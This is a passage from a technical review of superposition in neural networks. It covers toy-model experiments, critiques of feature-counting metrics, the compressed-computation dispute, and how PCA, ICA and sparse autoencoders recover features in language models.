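The choice of decoder matters still more for the even packing. Reading each feature with an inner product and the best offset, but no ReLU, gives a mean R² of −6, which is far worse than always predicting the average. Dividing all the readings by eight before choosing the offset raises it to 0.125, the highest possible for a linear decoder.

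### A missing normalisation

The mean dimensionality of Bal's network in the table is not the figure that Bal reports. The formula in the preprint is

‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

which has the squared norm in the numerator where the correct formula has its square. The two agree only for directions of length one. Bal reports a score of about 0.08 for every feature at p = 0.01, and multiplying this by the squared norm of 1.40 gives 0.11. Bal treats the low score as a possible third kind of arrangement, beyond dedicated dimensions and antipodal pairs. The corrected value is close to the 0.125 of an even packing.

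The error is more serious for dense inputs. In the linear solution, the numerator and denominator of Bal's formula are equal, so every feature scores exactly 1. Bal's results table therefore lists all 160 features as "dedicated" (scoring above 0.9), although the network has only 20 dimensions. The correct scores add up to at most 20, so no more than 22 features could pass that threshold.

This looks like more than a misprint. Bal works through an example with two unit-length features and a third whose direction is (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), and gives the third a score of 1. The correct score is about 2 × 10⁻¹². The table therefore can't be used as evidence of when superposition begins.

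The 8% and 82% figures in the m = d control came from the same formula and may be too high. A feature at right angles to all the others but with a squared norm of 1.2 would score 0.83 and wrongly count as sharing its dimension. The result after 8,000 steps is more reliable because a loss close to zero requires squared norms close to one, where the two formulas agree.

### When the features are unknown

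All the measures so far require either W or the true feature values, and a researcher studying an ordinary trained network has neither. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a substitute that uses an SAE. They train the SAE on the layer's activation vectors and add up each latent's activation over many inputs. Dividing by the total for all latents gives the latent's share sᵢ. They then calculate the entropy of the shares and turn it into an effective number of features:

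H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + s₃ ln s₃ + …)

effective number = e^H

If four latents have equal shares of the activation, their effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, it is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is the effective number divided by the layer's width, and a value above one is supposed to mean that the layer holds more features than dimensions.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks with 20 features in five dimensions and a wide range of activity rates. For each network, they trained an SAE with 40 latents and compared the result with a reference value calculated from W, finding a correlation of 0.94 across the networks. The sum of squared norms did much worse when they calculated it from the SAE's weights. It gave 0.1 to 0.7 features per dimension, while the reference values ranged from 1 to 4.

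They also applied the measure to small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, which do not have sparse inputs. As they compressed these networks, the effective number of features fell along with the width, the ratio did not rise above one, and performance eventually collapsed. This resembles the result of the dense-input control, although nobody had independently counted the features in these networks.

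The SAE's settings affect the effective number of features. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, this number levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept growing, and with a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed the features. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not to count features. Using it this way, they showed that training image classifiers on adversarial examples can raise or lower the effective number, contrary to the idea that such training always reduces superposition.

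Even with suitable settings, the SAE alone can produce a ratio above one. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, an SAE might learn nine latents for six orthogonal directions. If the combinations are equally common, the effective number is 9 and the ratio is 1.5, even though the six directions don't overlap. Similarly, an SAE that tiles a circle evenly with a hundred latents gives a ratio of 50, although the circle represents a single continuous quantity in two dimensions.

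## Does superposition arise when the setup does not build it in?

The standard toy model produces superposition under conditions that its designers chose. It supplies five things:

- Named features, so the network never has to work out what its features are.
- Sparse, independent values.
- A bottleneck.
- A loss that rewards keeping every feature.
- A ReLU after the readout.

Training determines how many features the network keeps, which ones, and along which directions. The network could have kept m features and dropped the others, as the linear version does, so the superposition is a real finding. But the existence of many sparse features worth keeping is an assumption of the setup, so the model can't be evidence for it. Later experiments changed or removed these conditions, which helps show how much each one matters.

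### Real word statistics

Prieto and colleagues' setup, Bag-of-Words Superposition, keeps the network but replaces the artificial features with words. They removed very common words, such as prepositions, from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used the 10,000 most frequent remaining words as features. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a word's value is 1 if it appears in them and 0 otherwise. The features are still known, but some are far more common than others, and many tend to appear together.

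Interference can help when features are correlated. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together, and a network without a ReLU had one dimension for both. If both have the direction 1/√2, then

h = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

f̂₁ = h/√2 = ½f₁ + ½f₂

This reading is exactly right because the two values are always equal. Half of it comes from the word itself and half from interference. The reading would be wrong only if one word appeared without the other, in which case both would read as ½.

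PCA finds solutions of this kind. If the data vary in no more than m dimensions, a linear network can reconstruct every feature perfectly. The interference on feature i is then (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which exactly replaces the part of fᵢ lost because wᵢ is shorter than unit length. This is linear superposition, since a linear decoder can read the features despite the overlap. Antipodal pairs are the standard example of non-linear superposition. The correlated pairs that Elhage and colleagues studied did not show helpful interference because the two features in a pair still varied separately, so merging them lost information.

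The two solutions need weights of different sizes. In the example, each direction has a squared length of ½, and the squared lengths add up to 1, the number of dimensions. A PCA-like solution has a total of m, the number of dimensions, because WᵀW is a projection onto m dimensions. A network that filters out interference with a ReLU needs a squared length of about one for every feature it stores, so its total can approach d, the number of features. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are 200 for the PCA-like solution and up to 10,000 for the ReLU network. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, therefore penalises the PCA-like solution less.

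A tight bottleneck also favours similar directions for related words, because there is little room to keep words apart but a few shared dimensions can capture much of their common variation. With 200 dimensions, the trained ReLU network formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names or sports terms, with similar directions. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The clusters resemble the groups of related latents that Bricken and colleagues attributed to similar effects on the output, but words that often appear together could produce the same pattern.

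A smaller experiment shows the change from one solution to the other. Prieto and colleagues generated data with twelve on/off features arranged like the months of a year, so that neighbours often occurred together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network put the features in a circle, as PCA does. With six to ten dimensions, it used antipodal pairs; six is the smallest number of dimensions that allows each pair to have its own. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own.

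### The circle of months

In WikiText-103, "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". Because of such correlations, the twelve month names form a circle in the data before any training, when projected onto their two largest principal components. A ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions learned directions for the months with the same circular order.

No two of these directions were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered the month words with an R² of 0.98, so the months are in linear superposition. A linear decoder could not recover twelve words that accurately from only two dimensions when the words can appear separately. The arrangement must therefore use more dimensions, with the circle being only its most visible part.

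Seasonal words line up with the months they occur with. "December" adds to the reading of "Christmas" when both are present. If a text mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, because the months are spread around the circle.

The effect does not depend on one data set or one kind of network. Prieto and colleagues found that weekdays formed a circle when they used text from OpenWebText, and that months formed a circle in a two-layer transformer they trained to predict which words had appeared so far. These results support Gupta and colleagues' point that circles can arise from patterns in the training data.

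### Sorting the two kinds of superposition

Most words in this setting needed the ReLU. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 4,073 words in non-linear superposition and 522, the most frequent ones, in linear superposition. The total is more than five words per dimension, so correlated data did not prevent superposition in the usual sense.

The threshold for counting a word as recovered was lenient, though, since an R² of 0.5 leaves half of the word's variance unexplained. Some of the recovery also comes from context. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5 on ordinary samples, but near zero when the word was the only one in the input. In 81% of the samples that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its recovery. The ReLU and a negative offset then suppressed false readings in texts that contained related words but not "Beatles".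 Context and the ReLU with its offset can thus work together on a single word, but a good score on ordinary text does not show that the network could recover the word without context.

A network can place a word near related words without storing enough to tell whether that word is present. Even words with an R² below 0.3 fell into meaningful clusters, near the words they occur with.

Linear superposition also makes the sparse and dense views harder to tell apart. If 10,000 words varied within exactly 200 dimensions, a researcher could describe the layer as 10,000 overlapping features or, without losing any information, as 200 continuous quantities. The 522 words in linear superposition are fewer than the network's 800 dimensions, so they do not by themselves show that the network stores more features than dimensions. The other 4,073 words are the better evidence for the sparse view.

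Bag-of-Words Superposition still supplies four of the five conditions: the words are named, there is a bottleneck, the loss rewards keeping every word, and the decoder has a ReLU. It removes the fifth, the independence of the features, and this changes their geometry a great deal.

### Sharing neurons with room to spare

Features can share neurons even without a bottleneck, if the random starting weights assign them to the same neuron and a sparsity penalty or noise keeps them there. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity, according to the survey by Shi and colleagues.

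An L1 penalty can cause superposition even when the setup does not build it in. The absolute values of a unit vector's entries add up to 1 if the vector lies along a single neuron, and to about 1.41 if it is spread equally over two. The penalty therefore pushes each feature onto one neuron, usually the one where its initial weight was largest. Two features that start out largest on the same neuron can both settle there. If the features are rare and their weights have opposite signs, training does little to separate them again in a network with a ReLU readout.

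Adding neurons does not easily prevent such collisions. If 1,000 features were each assigned at random to one of 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features would still share a neuron. Reducing the expected number of pairs to one would take about 500,000 neurons. This calculation, which also underlies the birthday problem, assumes that the starting weights alone decide the outcome. Longer training can sometimes undo the sharing, as in Bal's network with 20 features and 20 dimensions.

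A neuron that responds to two unrelated features is therefore not evidence that the layer had too few dimensions for its features. The feature directions here do overlap, unlike in a rotated basis, and two rare features in opposite directions on one neuron meet the two-part definition of superposition. But the layer as a whole may still store no more features than it has dimensions.

Ivanov and colleagues use "incidental" in another sense. Their term "incidental interference" describes unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, that share dimensions because they rarely occur together. This is ordinary superposition, in which sharing saves space. They contrast it with "structural interference", where features such as the days of the week share a subspace because they are related.

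### Tasks that do not name the features

In all the experiments so far, the experimenter chose what the network should store. In 2023, Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic found that the network could store something else when they trained the standard toy model repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, instead of on an endless supply of new ones. With few examples, the network memorised them. Its activation vectors for whole examples formed regular polygons, while the directions of the features showed no such order. With many examples, the network stored features instead, and their directions formed the familiar shapes.

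Nobody had designated the examples as features, so the setup did not fix in advance what the network would put in superposition. But the data still contained sparse features, and the network was still trained to reconstruct its input. Each input is also exactly one example, which makes the examples as sparse as possible. The network never has to recover two examples from the same activation vector, so the polygons do not show that it could recover several at once.

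Prieto and colleagues also trained two networks on tasks that do not require storing a list of features. One network received pairs from the 1,000 largest US cities and had to output the compass direction from one to the other. The other added whole numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so the inputs had no correlations that could produce a geometry.

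The city network learned a map, and a linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The addition network represented each number with sines and cosines, which place the numbers on circles. Prieto and colleagues then replaced everything outside these few directions with its average, which removed over 90% of the dimensions.

| Network | Unchanged | Only the map or circle directions kept | Those directions removed |
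|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions | 97.9% correct | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Addition modulo 113 | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

The network mostly relied on two continuous quantities, although it could have treated the 1,000 cities as 1,000 sparse features and packed them into overlapping directions. Prieto and colleagues call such continuous quantities value-coding features, in contrast to presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is present. The result shows that having many more possible inputs than dimensions is not enough to produce superposition, because a network can learn a few numbers per input if those are enough for the task. Prieto and colleagues designed the city task to be solvable by subtracting coordinates, so the result does not show how often this kind of solution is useful for modeling language.

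### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. This is called computation in superposition when the network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for a task called Universal AND, in which the network receives a long list of on/off features and has to compute, for every pair, whether both are on.

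The direct method uses one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both features are on. In the shared method, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active only when at least two features in its subset are on. To read one pair, the network averages the neurons connected to both features in the pair. Some of these neurons also respond to other pairs, but if few features are on at once, the average is nearly right.

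For a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. This result is asymptotic, and Shi and colleagues note that for a million features the main factor in the formula, the eighth power of the logarithm, is about 25 billion. Using one neuron per pair of features would take 500 billion neurons.

The proof does not show which circuits training produces. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the same task and found dense circuits, whereas the construction in the proof connects each neuron to only a small share of the inputs. Testing a trained network for readable ANDs would not show what it learned, because Hänni and colleagues showed that even a layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable if it is wide enough.

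### The compressed-computation dispute

In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a trained network that seemed to compute in superposition. It has 50 ReLU neurons and has to compute ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs. Each input is usually zero, and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. Ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of 1/6 when that feature is active, so a naive network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest has a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06, according to *Compressed computation is probably not computation in superposition*, a post by critics of the claim. The network also treated all 100 features about equally. This suggested that it was computing all 100 functions, although Braun and colleagues suspected that this "compressed computation" might differ subtly from computation in superposition.

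The critics, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to a side effect of the architecture. The network stores its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carries them directly to the output. Because random directions are not quite at right angles, a little of every input leaks into every output. The neurons have to correct this leakage, so their real target is

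yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Mᵢ₁x₁ + Mᵢ₂x₂ + Mᵢ₃x₃ + …

where M is a matrix of small, essentially random numbers.

Braun and colleagues instead thought that the residual connection helped the network to train but was not the source of the lower loss. If so, a network that had already learned to achieve the lower loss should keep it when the mixing term is removed. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with the mixing term and then continuing its training on clean targets. The loss immediately returned to the naive level. This experiment is decisive because it distinguishes whether the network needs the mixing term only to learn the solution or also to keep the loss low.

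Other results support the same conclusion. Networks trained on clean targets from the start never got below the naive loss when inputs were sparse. Random mixing matrices gave a similar advantage, which grew as the size of the matrix entries increased to about 0.03 and then shrank. Shi and colleagues point out that these are single runs without error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues do not claim to fully understand the trained network.

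There is also a mathematical reason to accept the critics' conclusion. The output layer has no ReLU, so the output is always a weighted sum of 50 fixed lists of 100 numbers, one list per neuron. Whatever the neurons compute, the output stays within a 50-dimensional subspace. The clean targets vary equally in practically all 100 directions, so about half of their variance lies outside any such subspace. If each input is active with probability p, the loss per active feature can't be lower than

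1/12 − p/32

At p = 0.01 this is 0.0830, almost exactly the naive loss. No network of this form could reach 0.06 on clean targets, with or without superposition.

Mixing lowers the limit because it makes the targets vary more in some directions than in others, so the 50 directions with the most variance contain more than half of the total. For a random symmetric M with entries of typical size 0.032, the typical overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the limit falls to about 0.055, which is close to the trained network's loss. This also fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons mostly read from and write to the 50 dimensions in which M has positive eigenvalues, the directions along which M stretches the targets.

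The critics were therefore right about the source of the gain. But the clean version of the task could not have rewarded computation in superposition, so its failure there is only weak evidence about whether networks compute this way elsewhere.

### Changing the loss

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Heimersheim also co-wrote both the original paper and the critique. According to a post on the same experiment, *Compressed computation under L^4 loss is likely computation in superposition*, the idea came from Lucius Bushnaq, another author of the original paper.

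With squared error, the network still computed half of the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than the naive solution's. All the other exponents tested between 2.5 and 8 also led to sharing.

A rough calculation shows why the exponent matters so much. Suppose one input has the value 1, and the network spreads its 50 dimensions evenly over the 100 features. The best linear solution gives the correct output a value of 0.5 and each of the other 99 outputs a false value of about 0.05.

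| Solution | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the features computed, half ignored (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dimensions spread evenly | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Spread evenly, all outputs multiplied by 1.6 | 0.68 | 0.006 |

Under squared error, the even solution and the naive one have the same loss. But a neuron shared by several features can't apply the ReLU to each of them separately, which probably makes the naive solution better. Under the fourth power, the many small false readings add little to the loss, so spreading the error out lowers it. Accepting larger false readings to bring the correct output closer to its target lowers the loss further. Shi and colleagues report that the trained network's outputs are about 0.81 times the correct values, close to the 0.8 in the last row.

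Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found that each feature activates a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and that each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The output layer approximately inverts this code. To test this, they moved the activations produced by one feature to the neurons of another feature's codeword of the same length. In every case, the largest output then belonged to the other feature. A network built from the same codewords with only three adjustable numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network.

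This is good evidence that training can produce shared neurons that compute many functions. How accurate they are depends on how we measure error. By squared error, a network that ignores half of its features does better than one whose outputs reach only 0.8 of their targets and that produces 99 small false readings. The code would be most useful if a later layer removed the false readings, but this network has no later layer.

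The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues does have such a step, a ReLU on its outputs, and it shared neurons when trained with an ordinary squared-error loss. Shi and colleagues describe how some of its neurons work together. One neuron wrongly excites an unrelated output, another inhibits that output more strongly, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero. The two networks differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that squared error does not prevent neuron sharing when a later step can remove the interference.

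### What superposition needs

Non-linear superposition seems to need three conditions: there are more items worth keeping than dimensions, few items are active at once, and small false readings barely increase the loss. Either a ReLU after the overlapping directions or a loss that gives small errors little weight can meet the third condition. If any condition is missing, sharing dimensions loses its advantage. Networks keep or blend only m quantities when inputs are dense, drop half of the functions when the output is linear and the loss is squared error, and learn a map when two coordinates are enough for the task.

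Non-linear superposition can arise among correlated features, as it did with thousands of correlated words. Correlations, weight decay and the width of the bottleneck affect whether the feature directions form antipodal pairs, clusters or circles, and how many features a linear decoder can read. Superposition can also arise when the experimenter does not specify which items the model stores, as the memorised examples show. Linear superposition requires strong correlations, but neither a ReLU nor sparse features, and in its pure form it amounts to a low-dimensional code.

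In every experiment that produced non-linear superposition, the inputs or targets contained rare items worth keeping. For a language model, such items would have to come from the text and the task of predicting it.

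## What SVD and ICA recover and miss

SVD and ICA are much older than SAEs, and their objectives are simple enough that we can work out in advance which features they can find. Barez and colleagues cite an early example from 1991, in which Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the hidden state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

### Directions of greatest variance

PCA subtracts the average from the activation vectors, then finds the direction along which they vary most. The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix, an m-by-m table of how each pair of entries varies together. Each later direction has the most variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to m directions. SVD does the same without subtracting the average. The first r directions give the lowest squared reconstruction error of any linear code with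 r numbers per vector.

PCA uses nothing about the data except C. If the features are independent and feature i has variance σᵢ², the additive model gives

C = σ₁²w₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂²w₂w₂ᵀ + σ₃²w₃w₃ᵀ + …

PCA returns exactly the feature directions when they are at right angles and the features' variances differ. It goes wrong if either condition fails. If two equally variable features have directions 60 degrees apart, the variance is greatest halfway between them, so PCA returns one axis for their sum and another for their difference. If the directions are at right angles but the variances are equal, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so any pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well. Ridgeway (2016) points out in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* that this makes PCA's axes hard to interpret.

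More data would not help, because m feature directions and their strengths take m² numbers to specify, and C contains only m(m + 1)/2 different ones. The difference, m(m − 1)/2, is how many numbers it takes to specify a rotation. Covariance therefore can't determine the features even without superposition, unless we also assume that their directions are perpendicular. It does determine the subspace in which the data vary, which is why PCA was a good tool for showing that the transformers with five separate belief states used about ten dimensions.

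### Rotating towards non-Gaussian directions

ICA uses the rest of the distribution to find the missing rotation. It starts with whitening, which subtracts the average and then stretches or shrinks the data until the variance is one in every direction. In the example with features 60 degrees apart, the variance along the line halfway between them is three times the variance at right angles to it. Whitening shrinks the data along that line and stretches them at right angles to it, which makes the feature directions perpendicular. The same happens with any m independent features in m dimensions.

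ICA then rotates the axes until the values along them look as little like a bell curve as possible. This works because a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so mixtures look more Gaussian than pure features. One measure is the excess kurtosis, which is the kurtosis minus 3 and equals zero for a Gaussian. If two whitened features each have an excess kurtosis of κ, a direction at an angle θ to the first has

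κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This is κ along either feature and only κ/2 halfway between them.

The review *Independent component analysis* gives three conditions under which ICA works: the components are independent, they are not Gaussian, and there are as many of them as dimensions, with directions that span the space. But according to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024), Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that, with m independent components in m dimensions, the data determine their directions if and only if at most one component is Gaussian. The sign, scale and order of the components remain arbitrary, so ICA does not rank its directions by importance as PCA does.

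Ridgeway compares PCA and ICA on small artificial images, each with one rectangle on the left and one on the right. Each rectangle independently takes one of three positions. Both methods reconstruct the images perfectly from four components, but PCA's components mix the two sides, while each ICA component describes only one side. Because there are six positions and only four components, ICA can't give each position its own component.

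Although ICA is limited to m components, these can describe 2m features in a toy network that stores its features as antipodal pairs. Each pair contributes a single quantity, f₁ − f₂, which is independent of the others and far from Gaussian, so ICA can find the axis of every pair. Positive values along an axis indicate one feature and negative values the other.

### Three features in a plane

The triangle from the toy models is harder. Take three independent on/off features, each active on 5% of inputs, with directions 120 degrees apart:

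w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

All three have the same variance σ², so the covariance matrix is

C = σ²(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ) = (3/2)σ²I

where I is the identity matrix. The variance is 1.5σ² in every direction of the plane. PCA finds the plane, but random variation in the sample decides which axes it returns. Two perpendicular features with variance 1.5σ², or a round Gaussian cloud, would give the same C, so PCA can't show that there are three features either.

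For ICA, whitening only changes the scale here, and the axes still have to be perpendicular. If the first axis lies along w₁, the second is 30 degrees from the lines through w₂ and w₃. The values along the two axes are then, apart from their scale,

s₁ = f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃

s₂ = (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃)

Rotating the axes doesn't remove the error, because the angles between the two axes and their nearest feature lines always add up to 30 degrees. One axis can match exactly while the other is off by 30 degrees, or both can be off, for example by 15 degrees each. The signs help again, because s₂ is positive when only the second feature is active and negative when only the third is. Someone who labelled the two sides of each axis separately could still notice all three features.

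ICA also may not choose an axis along a feature. Each feature has an excess kurtosis of 15, and every direction in the plane has exactly half that. A version of ICA that relies on kurtosis therefore has no preferred axes, like PCA. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, does depend on direction. It is largest along the three feature directions and zero at right angles to each, so a version of ICA that chose its first axis by skewness would find a feature.

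Similar errors arise in wider layers. If 768 features have random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest set of perpendicular axes has an average cosine of about 0.85 with them, or an angle of roughly 32 degrees. Whitening corrects this if there are no other features, as it did for the pair at 60 degrees. If there are many more features than dimensions and their directions are evenly spread, whitening changes almost nothing and the mismatch remains.

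### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Researchers also apply SVD to weight matrices, which is a different analysis with the same arithmetic. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix M, the SVD of M gives the input directions that M amplifies most and the output directions it maps them to. This analysis uses no data and describes what the layer would do to any input. The layer's outputs have covariance MCMᵀ, where C is the covariance of the inputs, so PCA of the outputs is guaranteed to match the SVD of M only if the inputs vary equally in every direction.

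An SVD can rank directions last even when the model relies on them. Cancedda used an SVD of the matrix that computes the next-token scores to choose which directions to remove from Llama 2. The model's attention sink depends on a very large activation at the first token, which lies mostly along directions that this SVD ranks last.

When singular values are equal, SVD has no preferred axes, whether it is applied to weights or activations. In the triangle example, the weight matrix W has two singular values, both √1.5, so its SVD doesn't identify the three feature directions, even though they are the columns of W. Shi and colleagues treat methods that decompose trained weights as a separate family from methods that decompose activations.

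### Dense features and the Gaussian limit

Suppose a network stores two independent Gaussian quantities, c₁ and c₂, with equal variance and perpendicular directions. The mixtures

(c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₂ − c₁)/√2

are also Gaussian, independent of each other and equal in variance. A network that stored these mixtures along axes turned by 45 degrees would produce exactly the same activation vectors. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* states the general point: whitened Gaussian data have the same distribution after any rotation. Different variances do not solve the problem, because Wang and Seigal show how to replace any two Gaussian sources with two mixtures of them that have other directions. PCA would return definite axes in that case, but they would be the right ones only if the network's own directions were perpendicular.

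This matters most for dense features. A sparse feature is far from Gaussian because it is usually zero, but a quantity that varies on every input may well be Gaussian. If several are, a method that works only from activation vectors can identify at most the subspace they span, not their individual axes. SAEs have the same limitation. If an SAE represents the two Gaussian quantities with two antipodal pairs of latents, its reconstruction error and L1 penalty are the same for every choice of perpendicular axes. Researchers who extract a low-rank dense part from a model, as Deng and colleagues did, can therefore compare its subspace with that of the top principal components, but the individual directions may have no meaning.

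ICA still returns axes inside a Gaussian subspace. *How Many Separable Sources?* warns that random fluctuations in the sample determine these axes, and that nearly Gaussian distributions can behave the same way at realistic sample sizes. Refitting ICA on new text is a simple check, since such axes should change while the subspace stays the same.

There are ways around the limit. Not every dense feature is Gaussian. For example, a token's position in texts of a fixed length is uniformly distributed, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2. Token order may also help. *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* notes that the limit applies to algorithms that ignore correlations between samples. In a text, the topic changes slowly and the part of speech changes with nearly every word, so a method that compared neighbouring tokens might separate two Gaussian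 signals that change at different speeds. Changing the activation vector and measuring the effect on the output also provides information that the vectors alone do not contain.

### More features than dimensions

The directions of sparse features can be identifiable even in superposition. If no feature is Gaussian, the distribution of the activation vectors determines the directions of any number of independent features, as long as no two directions lie on the same line. Wang and Seigal attribute this result to earlier work and extend it to the case in which one feature is Gaussian. In a layer of width m, the distribution then still determines the directions for almost every choice of up to m(m − 1)/2 of them, which is 294,528 for a width of 768.

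The triangle is identifiable by this standard, and only the requirement of perpendicular axes prevents standard ICA from finding it. Overcomplete ICA drops this requirement. The algorithm in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) estimates the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ instead of the directions wᵢ. It needs these matrices to be linearly independent, which limits it to m(m + 1)/2 features. In a plane the limit is three, which is the number of directions in the triangle.

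These results assume that the researcher knows the distribution exactly and that the features are independent, but word features such as "December" and "Christmas" are not. The results cover only the feature directions, so recovering the feature values still requires a nonlinear decoder.

Standard ICA may still find some features in a layer with many more features than dimensions. If a layer had 16,384 independent, equally common features with random directions in 768 dimensions, the same sizes as SynthSAEBench, the excess kurtosis along a feature's direction would be about twelve times that along a random direction. Individual features would therefore stand out. But ICA could return at most 768 axes, so it would find under 5% of the features even if each axis matched a different one.

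### An early comparison

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared SAE latents with directions from PCA and ICA, random directions and the neurons themselves. The researchers used the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model with a width of 512, and scored 150 directions per method. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each direction from text that activated it strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activations on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

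SAE latents scored highest overall, and ICA was the best of the alternatives. The SAE's advantage shrank in later layers. ICA scored about as well in layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. ICA was also at a disadvantage because it converged slowly and Cunningham and colleagues fitted it on only about four million activation vectors, fewer than they used for the SAEs and PCA.

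The SAEs in this comparison had twice as many latents as the layer had dimensions. SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions had similar interpretability scores, though they reconstructed the activation vectors less accurately. The benefit seems to come from looking for sparse directions, not from having more directions than dimensions. In line with this, directions with higher kurtosis were slightly easier to explain, with a correlation of about 0.2.

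In a second experiment, Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the directions could control the model's behaviour. They gave a larger Pythia model sentences in which two people go to a shop, one gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. They ran the model on two versions with different recipients and copied values from one run into the other, one direction at a time. They needed to replace fewer SAE latents than principal components to change the output by the same amount. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. They did not include ICA in this test.

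### Making ICA work on language models

*ICA Lens*, by Sida Liu and Feijiang Han, argues that such comparisons underestimated ICA because standard software handles language-model activations badly. In GPT-2 Small, with a million activation vectors per layer, the usual algorithm converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Liu and Han made three changes:

- They divided each activation vector by its length, so that the few tokens with enormous vectors would not dominate the fit. This raised the number of accepted layers to 8.
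- They accepted a layer once 95% of its components had stabilised, and marked the rest as unstable. This raised the number to 10.
- Where even this failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

The first change discards any information the network stores in a vector's length. It also makes each feature's contribution depend on which other features are active, so the additive model no longer holds exactly.

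Liu and Han fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In all three models, activations were close to Gaussian along random directions, less Gaussian along SAE directions, and least Gaussian along ICA directions. The SAE result is more informative because ICA maximises non-Gaussianity by design, while SAE training does not aim for it.

To test whether the components were interpretable, annotators examined 50 from each model, chosen at random from those that had converged. They labeled 142 of the 150 and were highly confident in 127 of those labels. The labels ranged from single words such as "after" to video-game discussion and repeated section headings. A second annotator then tested the 127 confident labels on new prompts and found 121 supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. Both rounds were part of the same project, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence.

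### Probing, intervention and overlap

Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs. The first trains a classifier to recognise a concept, such as world news, from only the few components that best separate examples with and without it. Before the test, Liu and Han split every ICA and PCA component into a positive and a negative side, so that one axis could represent two features. ICA did about as well as published SAEs in all three models and better than PCA. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it also did better than SAEs with smaller dictionaries. PCA and ICA have the same limit on the number of directions, so ICA's advantage over PCA shows that non-Gaussian directions work better here than high-variance ones.

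The second test removes the components most closely associated with a concept and checks whether performance drops more for that concept's classifier than for the others. ICA did better than the SAEs when a small or medium number of components were removed, and the SAEs matched or beat it when more were removed. This is partly because one of ICA's 2,304 components usually accounts for more of the activation vector than one of the SAEs' 16,384 latents, so removing a few ICA components has a larger effect. Liu and Han caution that this score can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings and should not be interpreted on its own.

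ICA and SAE directions agreed only partly. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE latent with the most similar direction. Among the components that annotators examined, the median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, and values ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.09 with the closest of 16,384 random latents, so the typical match is much better than chance, though far from exact. The matches may be inexact because ICA components blend several latents. For example, an equal blend of five perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with each.

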